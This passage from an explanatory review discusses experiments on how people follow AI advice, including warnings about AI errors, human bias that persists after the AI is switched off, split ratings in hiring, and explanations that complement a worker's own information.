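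Where warnings did reduce errors, they may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, or just made them less willing to agree with the AI. Warned participants accepted right advice as often as unwarned participants did, which suggests the first explanation. But the right answer was obvious in most of those images, so even someone who completely distrusted the AI would usually have given that answer. A fair test would need images on which the AI is right and people working alone often make mistakes.

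In the first experiment, people who saw no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%. They still followed its bad advice, so overestimating its overall accuracy can't explain their errors. Perhaps they did not realise that the AI's errors all fell on one kind of image, or they thought the AI could detect something in those images that they could not.

### Errors that continue without the AI

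Participants kept making some of the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical images on their own, while people who had never used it misclassified 6%, a significant difference. The participants had shown in practice trials that they understood the rule, and they could see the cells. They seem to have learned the AI's bias, as the people who judged sad and happy faces did.

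Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this lasting effect, because warned participants made errors on only 15% of the images and did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But they did not differ significantly from the unwarned group, which made errors on 24%, either. The second experiment makes it more likely that the warning helped, but the third does not establish that it did.

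In the first two experiments, neither the error figure nor the general warning significantly reduced people's tendency to extend the bias to new cases. These cases were images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than people who had never used it to classify these images the way the AI had classified the critical ones.

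The unassisted images came immediately after the assisted ones, so these experiments can't show whether the bias would last until the next day. If it lasts long enough, it could distort an employer's checks on an AI. Suppose a hospital switches off its software for an afternoon to see how well radiologists read scans alone. If they have learned the software's errors, they will repeat some of them, and the hospital will underestimate the software's harm. To avoid this, the hospital could test the radiologists before they start using the software, or compare them with colleagues who have never used it.

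### Separate ratings instead of one score

An overall score doesn't show how an AI reached its conclusion, and breaking the score into parts might encourage people to question it. Kupfer and colleagues tested this in the same hiring experiment. Half the participants saw one percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The separate ratings did not significantly change how many correct applicants people chose. The averages were 4.28 and 4.43 for the two jobs, compared with 4.17 and 4.26 with a single score. People spent longer on the opening page when it showed separate ratings, but did no more checking on the pages that revealed the AI's errors. Kupfer and colleagues advise against single scores, although their results give that advice little support.

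The separate ratings were still the AI's conclusions. If it failed to recognise a degree, it would give the applicant a low rating for education, and a recruiter would have no more reason to doubt that rating than a low overall score. She could find the mistake if she saw the degree certificate.

### Supplying what the worker lacks

Advice can improve sensitivity most directly by giving workers evidence they don't have. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of cases when she reads a scan alone. If the software only repeats what she has already seen, she still can't do better than 80%, and correlation neglect may make her overconfident. If it adds equally informative, independent evidence, such as a blood test result, she could be right on about 88% of cases by combining the two well.

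An explanation can do something similar by telling a worker whether the AI has taken her own information into account. Suppose software flags a loan applicant as high risk, and the loan officer knows that he started a new job last week. If the software flagged him for being unemployed, his chance of default is 10%. If it flagged him for missed payments, the chance is 60%. Both reasons are equally common, so without an explanation she should put the risk at 35%. If she approves only applicants below 20%, she will refuse all such applicants unless an explanation lets her identify and approve the half who were flagged for being unemployed.

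In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations of this kind, even when they complemented people's private information and made their decisions more accurate. Participants failed to think through what they would do after each possible explanation. The loan officer might similarly assume that she would refuse the applicant at 35% anyway, and never ask for the detail that would change her mind. An interface could show such details automatically, or prompt her to enter what she knows about the applicant and then show whether the software had used it.

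The notices in the chess experiment may also have alerted players to critical positions they would have missed. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the recommended moves "without calculating". But the experiment did not compare notices about positions players had missed with notices about positions they had already seen, which would test more directly whether new information is what helps.
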